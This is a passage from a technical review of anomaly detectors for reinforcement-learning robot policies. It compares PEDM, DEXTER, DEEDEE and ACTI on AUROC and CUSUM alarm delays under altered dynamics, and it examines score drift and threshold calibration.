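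DEXTER+C and PEDM+C add a CUSUM alarm without slack to the two detectors. The alarm's threshold comes from clean episodes and should produce a false alarm in 1% of them.

Nasvytis and colleagues first tested the detectors on robots with linked noise. They added the noise either to the observations or to the state, just before the simulator computed the next step. The policy had trained with the noise, which was present from the start, so again only the link was new at onset. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 28 of these 30 settings, while PEDM averaged 0.59 for noisy observations and 0.57 for noisy states. But DEXTER failed on Reacher, a robot arm, when the state noise had one-step links, with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.56.

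Two statistical change-point tests that monitor the observations directly scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on Reacher. They usually raised an alarm at one of the earliest steps of the episode. The arm moves toward a target in every normal episode, so a test for a shift in the mean can find one immediately. A dynamics model helps by removing the predictable part of the movement.

### Mass, action and force on CartPole and Reacher

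Nasvytis and colleagues reused the five types of dynamics change from 2023 on two MuJoCo tasks, CartPole and Reacher. As before, minor changes are 1%, except for the weak outside force, and mass is the only physical parameter changed. Each cell gives the minor result first and the severe result second.

| CartPole | PEDM, AUROC | PEDM+C, mean delay (steps) | DEXTER, AUROC | DEXTER+C, mean delay (steps) |
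|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 0.60 / 0.90 | 151.3 / 2.9 | 0.75 / 0.66 | 46.2 / 50.9 |
| Action gain | 0.59 / 0.94 | 153.1 / 1.7 | 0.76 / 0.64 | 44.8 / 50.4 |
| Action noise | 0.66 / 0.98 | 76.3 / 1.7 | 0.75 / 0.55 | 42.1 / 69.4 |
| Action offset | 0.82 / 1.00 | 200.0 / 1.1 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 44.0 / 52.8 |
| Outside force | 0.59 / 1.00 | 127.1 / 1.1 | 0.72 / 0.56 | 48.2 / 200.0 |

| Reacher | PEDM, AUROC | PEDM+C, mean delay (steps) | DEXTER, AUROC | DEXTER+C, mean delay (steps) |
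|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 0.64 / 0.56 | 199.3 / 201.0 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 53.7 / 52.1 |
| Action gain | 0.62 / 0.95 | 199.6 / 196.6 | 0.73 / 0.69 | 53.6 / 53.3 |
| Action noise | 0.59 / 0.99 | 200.8 / 52.7 | 0.72 / 0.62 | 51.9 / 129.9 |
| Action offset | 0.61 / 0.98 | 200.5 / 192.3 | 0.74 / 0.66 | 46.8 / 65.6 |
| Outside force | 0.74 / 0.98 | 200.1 / 200.8 | 0.76 / 0.69 | 44.0 / 55.2 |

PEDM+C detects every severe change on CartPole within three steps on average. RIQN's delay on its own version of CartPole was 3.6 steps, but it raised false alarms on 16% of clean steps. PEDM+C's target is a false alarm in 1% of clean episodes. If it comes close to that target, its CartPole result is much stronger than RIQN's.

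The delays for minor changes are harder to interpret because a miss counts as about 200 steps. A mean of 151 steps could mean that 76% of the episodes had no alarm and the others had one almost at once. If some alarms came late, the share of misses would be smaller, but not much below 30%, because the onset is random and many episodes end too soon after it for a long delay. PEDM+C therefore probably misses a 1% change in mass or action gain in between a third and three quarters of the episodes. It detects minor changes less reliably as well as more slowly, and the classical delay formula describes only the slower detection.

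On Reacher, PEDM barely detects a severe change in mass. Its AUROC of 0.56 is close to 0.50, the lowest value consistent with the averages that Haider and colleagues published. Overall, the two studies agree closely on severe changes. The five AUROCs for these changes in 2024 average 0.96 on CartPole and 0.89 on Reacher, compared with 0.96 and 0.90 in 2023.

Nasvytis and colleagues do not explain the low value for mass, but a plausible physical reason is that extra mass shows in acceleration, and an arm that has reached its target hardly accelerates. An offset or an outside force, by contrast, acts on the arm even when it is still.

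### An AUROC of 0.95 without an alarm

On Reacher, PEDM detects a severe change in action gain with an AUROC of 0.95, but PEDM+C takes 196.6 steps on average to raise an alarm. With a mean that high, at most about 2% of episodes could have had prompt alarms. For a severe external force, the AUROC is 0.98, but PEDM+C raises almost no alarms.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the CUSUM adds up their sizes. A few very large errors on clean steps hardly affect the order but can raise the alarm threshold too high for the CUSUM to reach.

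A hypothetical detector scores 0.01 on almost every clean step, but in one clean episode in twenty, a single step scores 5. After a fault, every step scores 0.03. The AUROC is above 0.999, because changed steps outscore all but one clean step in 4,000. But to limit false alarms to 1% of episodes, the threshold has to be about 5. Each changed step adds 0.019 to the total, so the alarm needs about 270 steps, more than the 200 in an episode.

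If the alarm used the logarithm of the score, the same spike would count for 6.2 and each changed step for 1.1, and the alarm would sound on the sixth step. Nasvytis and colleagues do not publish the clean scores, so it is uncertain whether such spikes caused the misses on Reacher. If they did, the dynamics model has detected the fault, and a better alarm rule could use that signal.

### Minor changes that score higher than severe ones

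DEXTER's results are odd in the opposite way, with a higher AUROC for the minor change than for the severe one in nine of the ten pairs. It also takes longer to detect the severe change in eight of them. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute the weak results on severe changes to DEXTER's need for a window of observations. A window can explain a delay of several steps, but not why a 1% change in action noise is easier to detect than a severe one.

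The ten minor results also vary little across tasks and changed parameters, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.76 and delays between 42 and 54 steps. They would probably vary more if the detector were responding to the change itself.

One possible explanation, which is a conjecture, is that DEXTER's score drifts over a normal episode. The onset is random, so early steps are mostly clean and late steps mostly changed. Suppose the onset is equally likely at any point and the score does nothing but rise with the step number. A step at fraction $u$ of the episode is then changed with probability $u$, and the AUROC over all episodes together is

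$$\int_0^1 2u\,(2u-u^2)\,du = \tfrac56 \approx 0.83 .$$

A score that tracked only elapsed time would therefore get an AUROC of 0.83 without any information about the robot, and a noisy version of it could easily get DEXTER's 0.71 to 0.76. A severe change that pushed the score in the opposite direction to the drift would bring the AUROC back towards 0.5. The matched-time comparison that Mittag and colleagues introduced in 2026 would separate the effect of drift from detection of the change.

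The direction of the drift would not matter, because Nasvytis and colleagues report either the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever is larger. A detector that scored changed steps lower than clean ones three times out of four would therefore get 0.75 instead of 0.25. This rule probably affected PEDM's minor results too. They average 0.64 on Reacher, whereas Haider and colleagues, who left values below 0.5 unchanged, found an average of 0.47 for the same types of change.

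The rule also makes it harder to compare AUROC with delay, since the CUSUM responds only when scores rise. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.82 for a minor action offset on CartPole but raised no alarms, which would make sense if its scores fell after onset. Spikes in the scores could produce the same pattern, and the table alone isn't enough to tell which occurred.

### The alarm threshold

As printed, the procedure for setting the threshold lets the running total go below zero, whereas in use the total resets to zero whenever it would become negative. For each clean episode, the procedure adds up the scores minus their mean and records the highest value the sum reaches. The threshold is the 99th percentile of these values.

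The following made-up clean episode has six steps.

| Step | Score minus the clean mean | Sum without reset (calibration) | Total with reset (alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.3 |

The calibration records a highest value of 0, but the alarm's total reaches 1.3 in the same episode. This can go wrong in only one direction. If $S_t$ is the sum without a reset, starting at $S_0=0$, the total with a reset is

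$$g_t = S_t - \min_{0\le j\le t} S_j .$$

The minimum is at most zero, so $g_t$ is at least $S_t$. The threshold can therefore be too low for the alarm, but not too high.

How much this matters depends on the clean scores. If they are independent and the episode is long, the false-alarm rate roughly doubles, from 1% of clean episodes to 2%, because $g_t$ then behaves like $|S_t|$ and downward excursions of $S_t$ count as well as upward ones. A 2% rate would still be acceptable for many uses.

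Drift can make the error far worse. Suppose clean scores are 0.1 below their mean for the first 100 steps and 0.1 above it for the last 100. Without a reset, the sum falls to −10 and climbs back to zero, so the threshold is close to zero. With a reset, the sum stays near zero for 100 steps and then climbs to 10, which triggers a false alarm in almost every clean episode. If the scores started high and ended low, both sums would peak at the same height and the mismatch would be harmless.

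DEXTER+C's delays may be similar on all the minor changes because normal upward drift can cross its alarm threshold, but this too is a conjecture. PEDM+C hardly ever raises an alarm on Reacher after a minor change, so it is unlikely to raise frequent false alarms there.

The mismatch is only a misprint if the released code resets the sum during calibration. If the code follows the printed procedure instead, the 1% target does not hold for the published delays. The most direct test is to count the alarms in fresh clean episodes, but the paper reports only the target rate, not a measured one.

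The number of calibration episodes, which the paper does not report, also matters. The 99th percentile of 50 values is close to their maximum, and even with a correct reset, about one in 51 new clean episodes would exceed that maximum. With only five clean episodes, as many as Haider and colleagues held back, the rate would be one in six.

Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors, using PEDM+C for severe changes and DEXTER+C for minor ones. The evidence for PEDM+C is good on CartPole but poor on Reacher. The evidence for DEXTER+C depends on alarms that might also sound when nothing has changed.

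### DEEDEE: two statistics instead of 794

The detector DEEDEE, published in 2025, keeps DEXTER's ten-step windows and isolation forests but calculates only two statistics for each feature. One is the mean of the ten values. The other measures how similar the latest value $x_{10}$ is to the nine before it:

$$k = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\right).$$

$k$ is close to $s$ if the feature has hardly moved, and close to zero if the latest value is far from the others. The constant $\sigma$ determines how far the latest value must be for $k to approach zero. The constant $s$, set to 1.5, should make no difference, because multiplying all the values by 1.5 does not change how an isolation forest's random splits separate them.

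DEEDEE detects autocorrelated noise even though neither of its statistics measures autocorrelation. In 23 of 24 tests with such noise on CartPole and Reacher, it had a higher AUROC than PEDM. *DEEDEE* leaves the reason as an open question, but the window mean offers a simple explanation. Ten independent values largely cancel, so the standard deviation of their mean is only 32% of that of a single value. With a one-step autocorrelation of $\phi = 0.95$ and the same overall noise, the values stay on one side of zero for longer, and this figure rises to 92%. Autocorrelated noise therefore produces window means that are typically almost three times as large.

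DEEDEE also trains much faster than PEDM and DEXTER. On 45 Pusher episodes of 100 steps each, with an NVIDIA RTX 2080 graphics card, it trained in about 2 seconds, while PEDM took 4 minutes and DEXTER took 20. But training happens only once, and the comparison does not include the time needed to score a step, which determines whether a detector can keep up with a robot.

The results for the five types of change from 2023 cover two robot arms, Pusher and Reacher, but not CartPole. They list mass and the actuator changes separately. The minor AUROC again comes first in each cell.

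| Change | PEDM, Pusher | DEXTER, Pusher | DEEDEE, Pusher | DEEDEE, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Action gain | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.85 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.65 |
| Action noise | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| Action offset | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Outside force | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.65 |

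On Pusher, DEEDEE scores higher than PEDM in nine of the ten comparisons. On Reacher, PEDM still scores much higher than DEEDEE for severe changes in the action and for a strong outside force, with AUROCs from 0.95 to 0.99.

DEEDEE's AUROC is the same for minor and severe changes in seven of its ten pairs. If a 1% change and a severe one give the same AUROC, the score probably reflects something other than the change. Nine of DEEDEE's ten values on Pusher lie between 0.83 and 0.85, almost exactly the AUROC that elapsed time alone would give.

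Tests with one statistic at a time also fit the drift conjecture. On Reacher, the similarity statistic alone gives AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55, close to guessing, while the window mean gives 0.63 to 0.70. An arm that moves from its starting position to a target has different mean joint angles early and late in every normal episode, so the window mean can indicate how far the episode has advanced.

On Reacher, DEEDEE has an AUROC of 0.72 for both a severe mass change and a 1% change, so its lead over PEDM's 0.56 on the severe change may not mean that it detects the change. DEXTER's scores are also close, at 0.71 for the minor change and 0.73 for the severe one in the 2024 table. The 2025 table lists 0.85 and 0.88 for the same two tests. These values look like a copying error, because the same pair appears for DEXTER on Pusher and all of DEXTER's other Reacher values are unchanged from 2024.

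*DEEDEE* also announces a version with a CUSUM alarm, DEEDEE+C, but reports no detection delays or false-alarm rates for it. This leaves no basis for comparing how quickly DEEDEE and PEDM+C would raise an alarm after a change in mass or actuator strength.

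## 2026: graded severity and controls for scores that drift on clean runs

In 2026, Mittag and colleagues published two studies that control for score drift on clean runs. This drift is the suspected reason why DEXTER and DEEDEE had similar AUROCs for minor and severe changes. One of the studies, OOD-RL-Bench (July), also tests PEDM on five sizes of the same change. PEDM's AUROC rose steadily with the size of the change, from 0.61 to 0.93, but its alarms came late or not at all. Even for the largest change, its mean delay was 297 steps out of a possible 334.

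### Nine faults on LunarLander

The July experiments use LunarLander, which runs on Box2D. The agent observes the craft's position, velocity, tilt and angular velocity, and whether each leg touches the ground. At each step it fires the main engine, the left engine, the right engine or none. Mittag and colleagues trained one policy, which earned a mean return of about 230. They fitted eight detectors to 30 clean runs of up to 500 steps, then tested them on 20 altered runs for each of nine faults. Every fault began at step 166.

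Five of the faults corrupt the recorded observations after a clean run, so they don't affect the flight. The other four act during the flight. One is a stuck actuator, and three scale the dynamics constantly, gradually, or only when the main engine fires.

PEDM and ensemble disagreement use a dynamics model. Mahalanobis distance and kernel density measure how unusual the current state is, and an autoencoder's score is its error in reconstructing that state. A windowed-feature detector calculates statistics such as the mean and spread of recent observations. Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly the craft's path separates from a similar clean one. The eighth detector is a CUSUM.

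### What dynamics scaling does to the lander

At each step after onset, the experimenters multiply the simulator's computed change in state by $1 + 1.5\sigma$, where the severity $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, and write the result back into the simulator before the policy acts again. At $\sigma = 0.8$ the factor is 2.2, so a craft that would have dropped 1 cm in a step drops 2.2 cm.

Scaling stands in for a change in mass, friction or actuator gain but leaves all the physical parameters unchanged. A heavier lander would fall with the same acceleration and respond less to its engines. Scaling instead makes the lander fall faster, coast further and respond more to its engines, all by the same factor. The closest physical equivalent is a longer time step, as if the controller had started issuing commands too slowly.

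| Scale factor | PEDM, matched-time AUROC | Clean steps flagged when 95% of changed steps are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 1.3 | 0.71 | 56% |
| 1.6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| 1.9 | 0.88 | 29% |
| 2.2 | 0.93 | 17% |

At a factor of 1 nothing changes, so the AUROC is 0.5 by construction. It rises by about 0.11 for each of the first two 15-percentage-point increases in the size of the change, then more slowly. A straight line through the first points would give an AUROC of about 0.54 for a 5% change, barely above chance.

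The last column gives the percentage of clean steps flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of changed steps, which shows how much the two sets of scores overlap. A detector with no information would flag 95% of clean steps. PEDM flags 17% at a factor of 2.2, or about 57 of the 334 clean steps that correspond to the altered part of a run. An operator could choose a stricter threshold, since an alarm doesn't need to catch every changed step.

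The sweep shows sensitivity more clearly than the minor and severe tests of 2023, because the detector and the type of change stay the same. But it covers only one policy, with 20 runs per size, and its scale factors don't convert into percentages of mass or friction. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) suggests that such results may be predictable without a sweep. Across 13 changes injected into a real robot arm's commands or servos, the measured AUROC correlated at 0.84 with values predicted from nominal data.

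### Detection on runs without a fault

To measure drift, Mittag and colleagues took clean runs and labelled every step from 166 onward as changed, although nothing had changed. They then computed the AUROC as usual. A detector whose scores do not depend on the time step should get about 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC on clean runs | Matched-time AUROC, mean of nine faults | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
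| PEDM | 0.68 | 0.87 | 272 |
| Windowed features | 0.64 | 0.84 | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.38 | 0.73 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.67 | 0.72 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.46 | 0.71 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.66 | 0.65 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.81 | 0.54 | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.64 | 0.50 | 146 |

Six of the eight detectors reach an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.81 with no fault present. Over the nine faults, Lyapunov divergence scores 0.90 when early steps serve as the clean examples, as in an ordinary test, but only 0.54 when the clean steps come from the same part of the episode as the faulty ones. PEDM falls less, from 0.94 to 0.87.

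A made-up example shows how a rising score imitates detection. The fault begins at step 4 and adds 0.5 to each score.

| Step | Score, clean run | Score, altered run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.5 |

In the altered run, every late score is higher than every early one, so the AUROC is 1. The clean run also gives an AUROC of 1, so this result is not evidence that the scores detect the fault. The matched-time comparison uses steps 4 to 6 of both runs. The altered run's score is higher in six of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Without the fault, the two sets of scores would be identical and the AUROC would be 0.5.

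In the example, drift still lowers the AUROC after matching. The fault raises the score at every step, but the AUROC is only 0.67 because the comparison pools the three steps, and the altered score at step 4 is lower than the clean scores at steps 5 and 6. A detector that subtracted the usual score for each step would separate the two runs perfectly.

Subtracting the clean-run AUROC from the ordinary AUROC is a poor substitute for the matched-time AUROC. Mittag and colleagues report this difference plus 0.5 as a diagnostic. For PEDM it is about 0.76, well below the matched-time AUROC of 0.87. A detector that separated every changed step perfectly could reach only 0.82 if its clean-run AUROC were 0.68.

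Researchers who study anomalies in recorded time series had found a related problem earlier. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) points out that many anomalies in the widely used Yahoo data lie near the end of the series, perhaps because many systems run until they fail. A method that always marks the last point as an anomaly therefore has a good chance of being right.

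RIQN's AUROC of 0.82 on LunarLander also came from comparisons within an episode, and its drift remains unmeasured.

The altered run and its matched clean twin start from the same random seed, but the craft follows a different path once the fault acts. A detector can then get credit for noticing an unfamiliar position as well as the altered physics. This is useful for an operator who only wants to know that something is wrong, but it makes the sweep an imperfect measure of how well PEDM detects the change in dynamics.

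### Good rankings and late alarms

For each fault that acts during the flight, the next table compares the detector that has the best matched-time AUROC with the one that has the shortest mean delay. Runs without an alarm count as a delay of 334 steps.

| Fault | Best AUROC | Its mean delay | Shortest mean delay | AUROC of the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant scaling (factor 2.2) | PEDM, 0.93 | 297 | Windowed features, 27 | 0.90 |
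| Gradual scaling | PEDM, 0.87 | 326 | Windowed features, 81 | 0.80 |
| Scaling only with the main engine | PEDM, 0.64 | 334 | CUSUM, 146 | 0.47 |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density, 0.92 | 45 | Mahalanobis distance, 32 | 0.89 |

For constant scaling, PEDM's mean delay implies an alarm in at least three of the 20 runs, but the others may have had a late alarm or none. Alarms can be late or missing because PEDM's threshold is the highest score on held-out clean data instead of a high percentile, so a single unusual clean step can set it. On LunarLander, that step may well be a touchdown, when a leg hits the ground and the velocity changes abruptly. A fault in mid-flight would then have to cause a larger prediction error than the hardest clean landing.

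The detectors did not have a common false-alarm rate, so the comparison with windowed features partly reflects their thresholds. A lower threshold would have made PEDM faster but caused more false alarms. False alarms alone are unlikely to explain the 27 steps, though, because the same detector with the same threshold took 225 steps on average for another of the nine faults, and frequent random alarms would have shortened that delay too.

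The gradual fault reaches full strength after 200 steps. If its final factor is also 2.2, averaging PEDM's AUROC in the sweep over the factors that occur during the ramp and the 134 steps after it gives a rough prediction of 0.84, close to the measured 0.87. The gradual change is therefore about as hard for PEDM to rank as its average size would suggest. The windowed features raise an alarm after 81 steps on average, when the factor would be about 1.5.

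Mittag and colleagues expected CUSUM to suit this gradual fault, but it did not score highest, and its mean AUROC over all nine faults is no better than guessing. One possible reason is that CUSUM's running total also rises on clean runs. Neither 2026 study tests PEDM+C, which had detected severe changes on CartPole within three steps.

### A change tied to one action

When the scaling applies only while the main engine fires, PEDM raises no alarm in any of the 20 runs. Its AUROC of 0.64 is the highest of the eight detectors, but it would have to flag 88% of clean steps to catch 95% of the changed ones.

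The low AUROC may be mostly a matter of labelling, since steps with the main engine off also count as changed, although the simulator works normally on them. If PEDM separates the affected steps as well as it does under constant scaling and guesses on the rest, its AUROC is

$$0.5 + 0.43\,p ,$$

where $p$ is the share of steps with the main engine on. The measured value would then correspond to firing on about a third of steps. Mittag and colleagues do not report the share, so this remains a guess. Steps without the fault cannot explain the missing alarms, however, since one high score would have been enough. PEDM's threshold was simply too high. The fastest detector is not a remedy, because CUSUM's AUROC of 0.47 means that its alarms would probably have come without the fault.

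The detectors rank differently when an actuator is stuck. The simulator repeats a held engine action on some or all steps, while PEDM receives the action that the policy commanded. If the two actions happen to coincide, the transition is normal and PEDM has no error to detect. Meanwhile, the craft leaves its usual path, and kernel density detects the unusual state. Mittag and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that a density method identifies actuator faults, because it responds to where the fault takes the craft. Such an alarm may come too late if the operator wants to prevent the fault's consequences.

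### Predicting each transition backwards

In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues tested action-conditioned transition irreversibility (ACTI). As noted in connection with PEDM, this detector benefits slightly from receiving the action. It is based on fluctuation theorems from statistical physics, which compare the probability of a path with that of the same path run backwards.

ACTI tries to distinguish changed physics from transitions that are always hard to predict, such as a touchdown. It uses two networks fitted to clean runs:

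1. The forward network receives the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, and predicts the change to the next state.
2. The reverse network receives the next state $s_{t+1}$ and the same action, and predicts the change back to $s_t$.
3. A Gaussian fitted to each network's clean errors converts its error into a log-likelihood. The contrast is

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

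4. The detector compares the contrast with its clean mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ at the same time step,

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)} .$$

5. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of $z_t$.

If a transition is equally hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel in the contrast. The fourth step removes the background trend. Suppose the clean contrast averages 0 at step 50 and 2 at step 300, with a standard deviation of 0.5 at both steps. A contrast of 2 then gives a $z_t$ of 4 at step 50 and 0 at step 300.

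This correction works only when episodes start at a known moment and unfold in much the same way. It doesn't suit a robot that runs continuously, because no moment in its operation corresponds to, say, step 300 of a clean run. The profile also came from only 20 clean runs per policy, so each standard deviation is uncertain by roughly 16% even if the contrasts are Gaussian.

### Which part of the method helps

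The November experiments cover six environments: LunarLander, Acrobot, the MuJoCo robots HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies for each environment and repeated the whole procedure for every policy. Before running any detector, they chose five fault sizes by measuring how strongly each setting altered the runs of a pilot policy. The sizes correspond to about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect they could achieve.

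Four faults met their requirements in all six environments: sensor noise, zeroed readings, a shift in the observations, and the stuck actuator. Averaged over these faults, ACTI's matched-time AUROC is 0.958 and PEDM's is 0.917. The gap is widest for the weakest faults, where ACTI scores 0.923 and PEDM scores 0.827, and shrinks to 0.02 or less for the strongest.

The reverse network adds nothing measurable to this lead. A version called ACTI-Forward uses only the forward network, with the same correction and averaging. Its AUROC does not differ significantly from ACTI's, and it raises its alarm 2.2 steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend it over their main method. They suggest that the correction for each time step already removes much of the shared difficulty, and that the two networks may make related errors because they learn from the same transitions.

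For scaled dynamics, the subtraction could make detection worse. If every change in state is 20% too large, the forward network's prediction is wrong by about 20% of the normal change, and so is the reverse network's. When the two networks have similar error distributions, both log-likelihoods fall by similar amounts, and the subtraction cancels much of the fault's effect on the score. The study does not report ACTI-Forward's results for scaled dynamics, which would show whether this happens.

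Averaging over time matters most. For medium-sized faults, averaging over 20 steps instead of one raises ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but adds four steps to the delay. This 0.040 gain is about the same as ACTI's overall lead of 0.041 over PEDM, whose scores were not averaged, so averaging them the same way might close most of the gap. Correcting for the time step adds another 0.009 to ACTI's AUROC and shortens the delay by 16 steps.

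The controls also reduced the apparent benefit of giving the detector the action. The AUROC gain was 0.09 in a pilot with one policy and comparisons within each episode, but 0.01 with matched times and ten policies.

In a clean-run test like July's, eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, distinguished late steps from early ones. DEXTER did not, which is evidence against the conjecture that drift explains its similar results for minor and severe changes in 2024. That evidence is inconclusive because the six environments include neither Reacher nor the MuJoCo CartPole. Drift also varies between tests of the same detector. Ensemble disagreement passed in November after reaching 0.67 on clean LunarLander runs in July.

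### Altered dynamics in the November study

The averages over four faults are of little use for judging how well changed physics is detected, because Mittag and colleagues do not list the stuck actuator separately from the three observation faults. They do report results for scaled dynamics in the environments where scaling was feasible. The table gives the matched-time AUROCs for LunarLander and Acrobot, a classic control task, averaged over the five sizes.

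| Change | Single forward network | PEDM | Ensemble disagreement | DEXTER | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, constant scaling | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| LunarLander, gradual scaling | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Acrobot, constant scaling | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Acrobot, scaling with one action | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

PEDM's 0.79 for constant scaling on LunarLander equals the average of the five values in the July sweep. The two studies may have used different scale factors, but the 0.79 covers ten policies, so the agreement makes it less likely that the July results were specific to the one policy tested there.

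ACTI's advantage over PEDM almost disappears here. The differences are between −0.01 and 0.02, and on LunarLander they are well within the statistical uncertainty. PEDM beats the single forward network by 0.06 to 0.10, although the two were nearly equal on the four main faults, so an ensemble with Gaussian outputs seems to help more with altered dynamics than the averages on those faults suggested. But ACTI does as well with two single networks, and it scores a transition about 127 times faster than PEDM.

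Ensemble disagreement scores close to chance in all four rows, which supports the explanation that corrupted readings caused its much higher average on the main faults. It scored 0.84 for constant scaling on Breakout, but there the experimenters scale the observations that the policy receives.

This study includes no scaled dynamics from its three MuJoCo robots. Severe scaling made those simulations numerically unstable, and Mittag and colleagues excluded constant and gradual scaling from all three. Scaling tied to one action also failed to qualify on these robots. The only fault that affects their motion is the stuck actuator, which holds some joint commands at their values from before the fault began.

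### Short delays at a high false-alarm rate

In November, PEDM took 12.5 steps on average to detect a fault, ACTI took 11.1 and the single forward network took 11.8. PEDM had averaged 272 steps over the nine faults in July. Its threshold was now the 95th percentile of clean scores, but the faults and most of the environments had also changed.

At that threshold, about 5% of clean steps cause an alarm, or about 50 alarms in a clean run of 1,000 steps. Random alarms at this rate would come after 20 steps on average, so delays of 11 to 13 steps are only moderately better than chance. False alarms cluster, however, so the true wait for one is longer, especially for ACTI, which averages over 20 steps.

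DEXTER's results suggest how much a stricter limit on false alarms can delay detection. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, DEXTER took 46 steps to detect an anomaly. DEXTER+C sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the highest totals from clean episodes, so about one clean episode in 20 should contain a false alarm. Its mean delay was 132 steps. PEDM and ACTI had no such per-episode limit, and the study doesn't report delays for scaled dynamics separately, so it doesn't show how quickly either method would detect altered physics at a false-alarm rate an operator could accept.

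## Do changes that lower return go unseen?

The dangerous combination is a change that lowers the return without raising an alarm. Missing a harmless change does little damage, and an alarm about a change that the policy can handle causes at most a needless stop. The table gives a published example of each combination of return and alarm. Three come from Haider and colleagues, and the falling Hopper comes from *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026), a study of drifting sensors on MuJoCo robots.

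| | Return falls | Return roughly holds |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reacts | Severe changes on HalfCheetah: AUROC 0.93, return down 15% | Severe changes on CartPole: AUROC 0.96, return down 2% |
| Detector does not react | Sensor drift on Hopper: a fall about 25 steps after onset, no alarm | Changes of 1% on four tasks: AUROC 0.47 to 0.58, return within 1% of normal |

Hong's robot had false readings, but its physics were normal. It is harder to establish whether changes in friction, mass or actuators can also lower return without being detected, because detection studies provide little information about return and studies of return rarely test a detector.

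### Why equal errors can have unequal costs

A one-step score measures how far a transition departs from the prediction, but the return depends on how that departure affects later rewards. A CartPole episode ends when the pole's angle or the cart's position passes a limit. An error of 0.01 radians in the angle is about 5% of the 0.21-radian limit, and an error of 0.01 in the position is 0.4% of its limit, but both add the same amount to a score that treats all features alike.

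Errors also build up differently under different policies. Suppose a weak motor leaves the pole $b$ radians further over on every step than the model predicts, and a fraction $\rho$ of the existing tilt remains after the policy's correction. The tilt then follows

$$x_{t+1} = \rho\,x_t + b$$

and approaches $b/(1-\rho)$. With $b = 0.005$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the pole settles at a tilt of 0.05 radians and the episode continues. With $\rho = 0.98$, the tilt heads for 0.25 radians and passes the limit after about 90 steps. The prediction error is 0.005 per step in both cases, so the detector has the same evidence about a harmless fault and a fatal one.

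Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a related fact to make an agent more robust. Their agent plans its actions with a learned dynamics model. At each step of a plan, the method shifts the predicted next state by a small vector $\delta$, and picks the $\delta$ of limited length that most reduces the expected future return $V$. To first order, the shift changes this value by

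$$\nabla V(s)\cdot\delta .$$

A shift $\delta$ against the gradient of the value lowers the value, while a shift of the same length at right angles to the gradient leaves it unchanged. The one-step error is the same for both shifts because it measures only the length of $\delta$.

### The case that missed changes do little harm

The main evidence that changes that lower return are detected comes from the 2023 tests of PEDM, in which the 1% changes it missed had almost no effect on return. The severe changes it detected lowered the return on Pusher by 9%. For Reacher, the results table lists a change of +12%, but Reacher's returns are negative, so this is probably a drop in return divided by a negative number. Haider and colleagues write that the return visibly suffered in most severe scenarios, with CartPole the exception.

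Their best evidence comes from Reacher, where they pushed the robot's forearm with a constant force ranging from zero to about 15 in the simulator's units. They plotted AUROC and return at each force, averaged over 100 episodes. As the force grew, the return fell but stayed between roughly −44 and −52, a loss of up to about 18%. The detectors improved as the return fell, and PEDM already detected the force very well when the return had dropped only slightly. Haider and colleagues conclude that PEDM can detect disturbances before they reduce performance below an acceptable level.

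Prediction error should rise before return drops, because a feedback policy can maintain return by correcting for a disturbance that the dynamics model does not predict. For example, a cart can hold its position against an actuator offset while the model mispredicts the effect of each action. In such tasks, prediction error grows with the disturbance from the start, and return drops only when the policy can no longer compensate.

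Alegre and colleagues' method failed to detect wind on HalfCheetah, but the same policy did well with and without it. This also supports the optimistic view that undetected changes tend not to lower return.

### What the Reacher sweep leaves out

In the sweep, PEDM detects the disturbance "before" the return drops, meaning at a smaller force than it takes to lower the return. The sweep does not measure whether an alarm comes at an earlier time step than the loss. It also plots AUROC, which requires no threshold.

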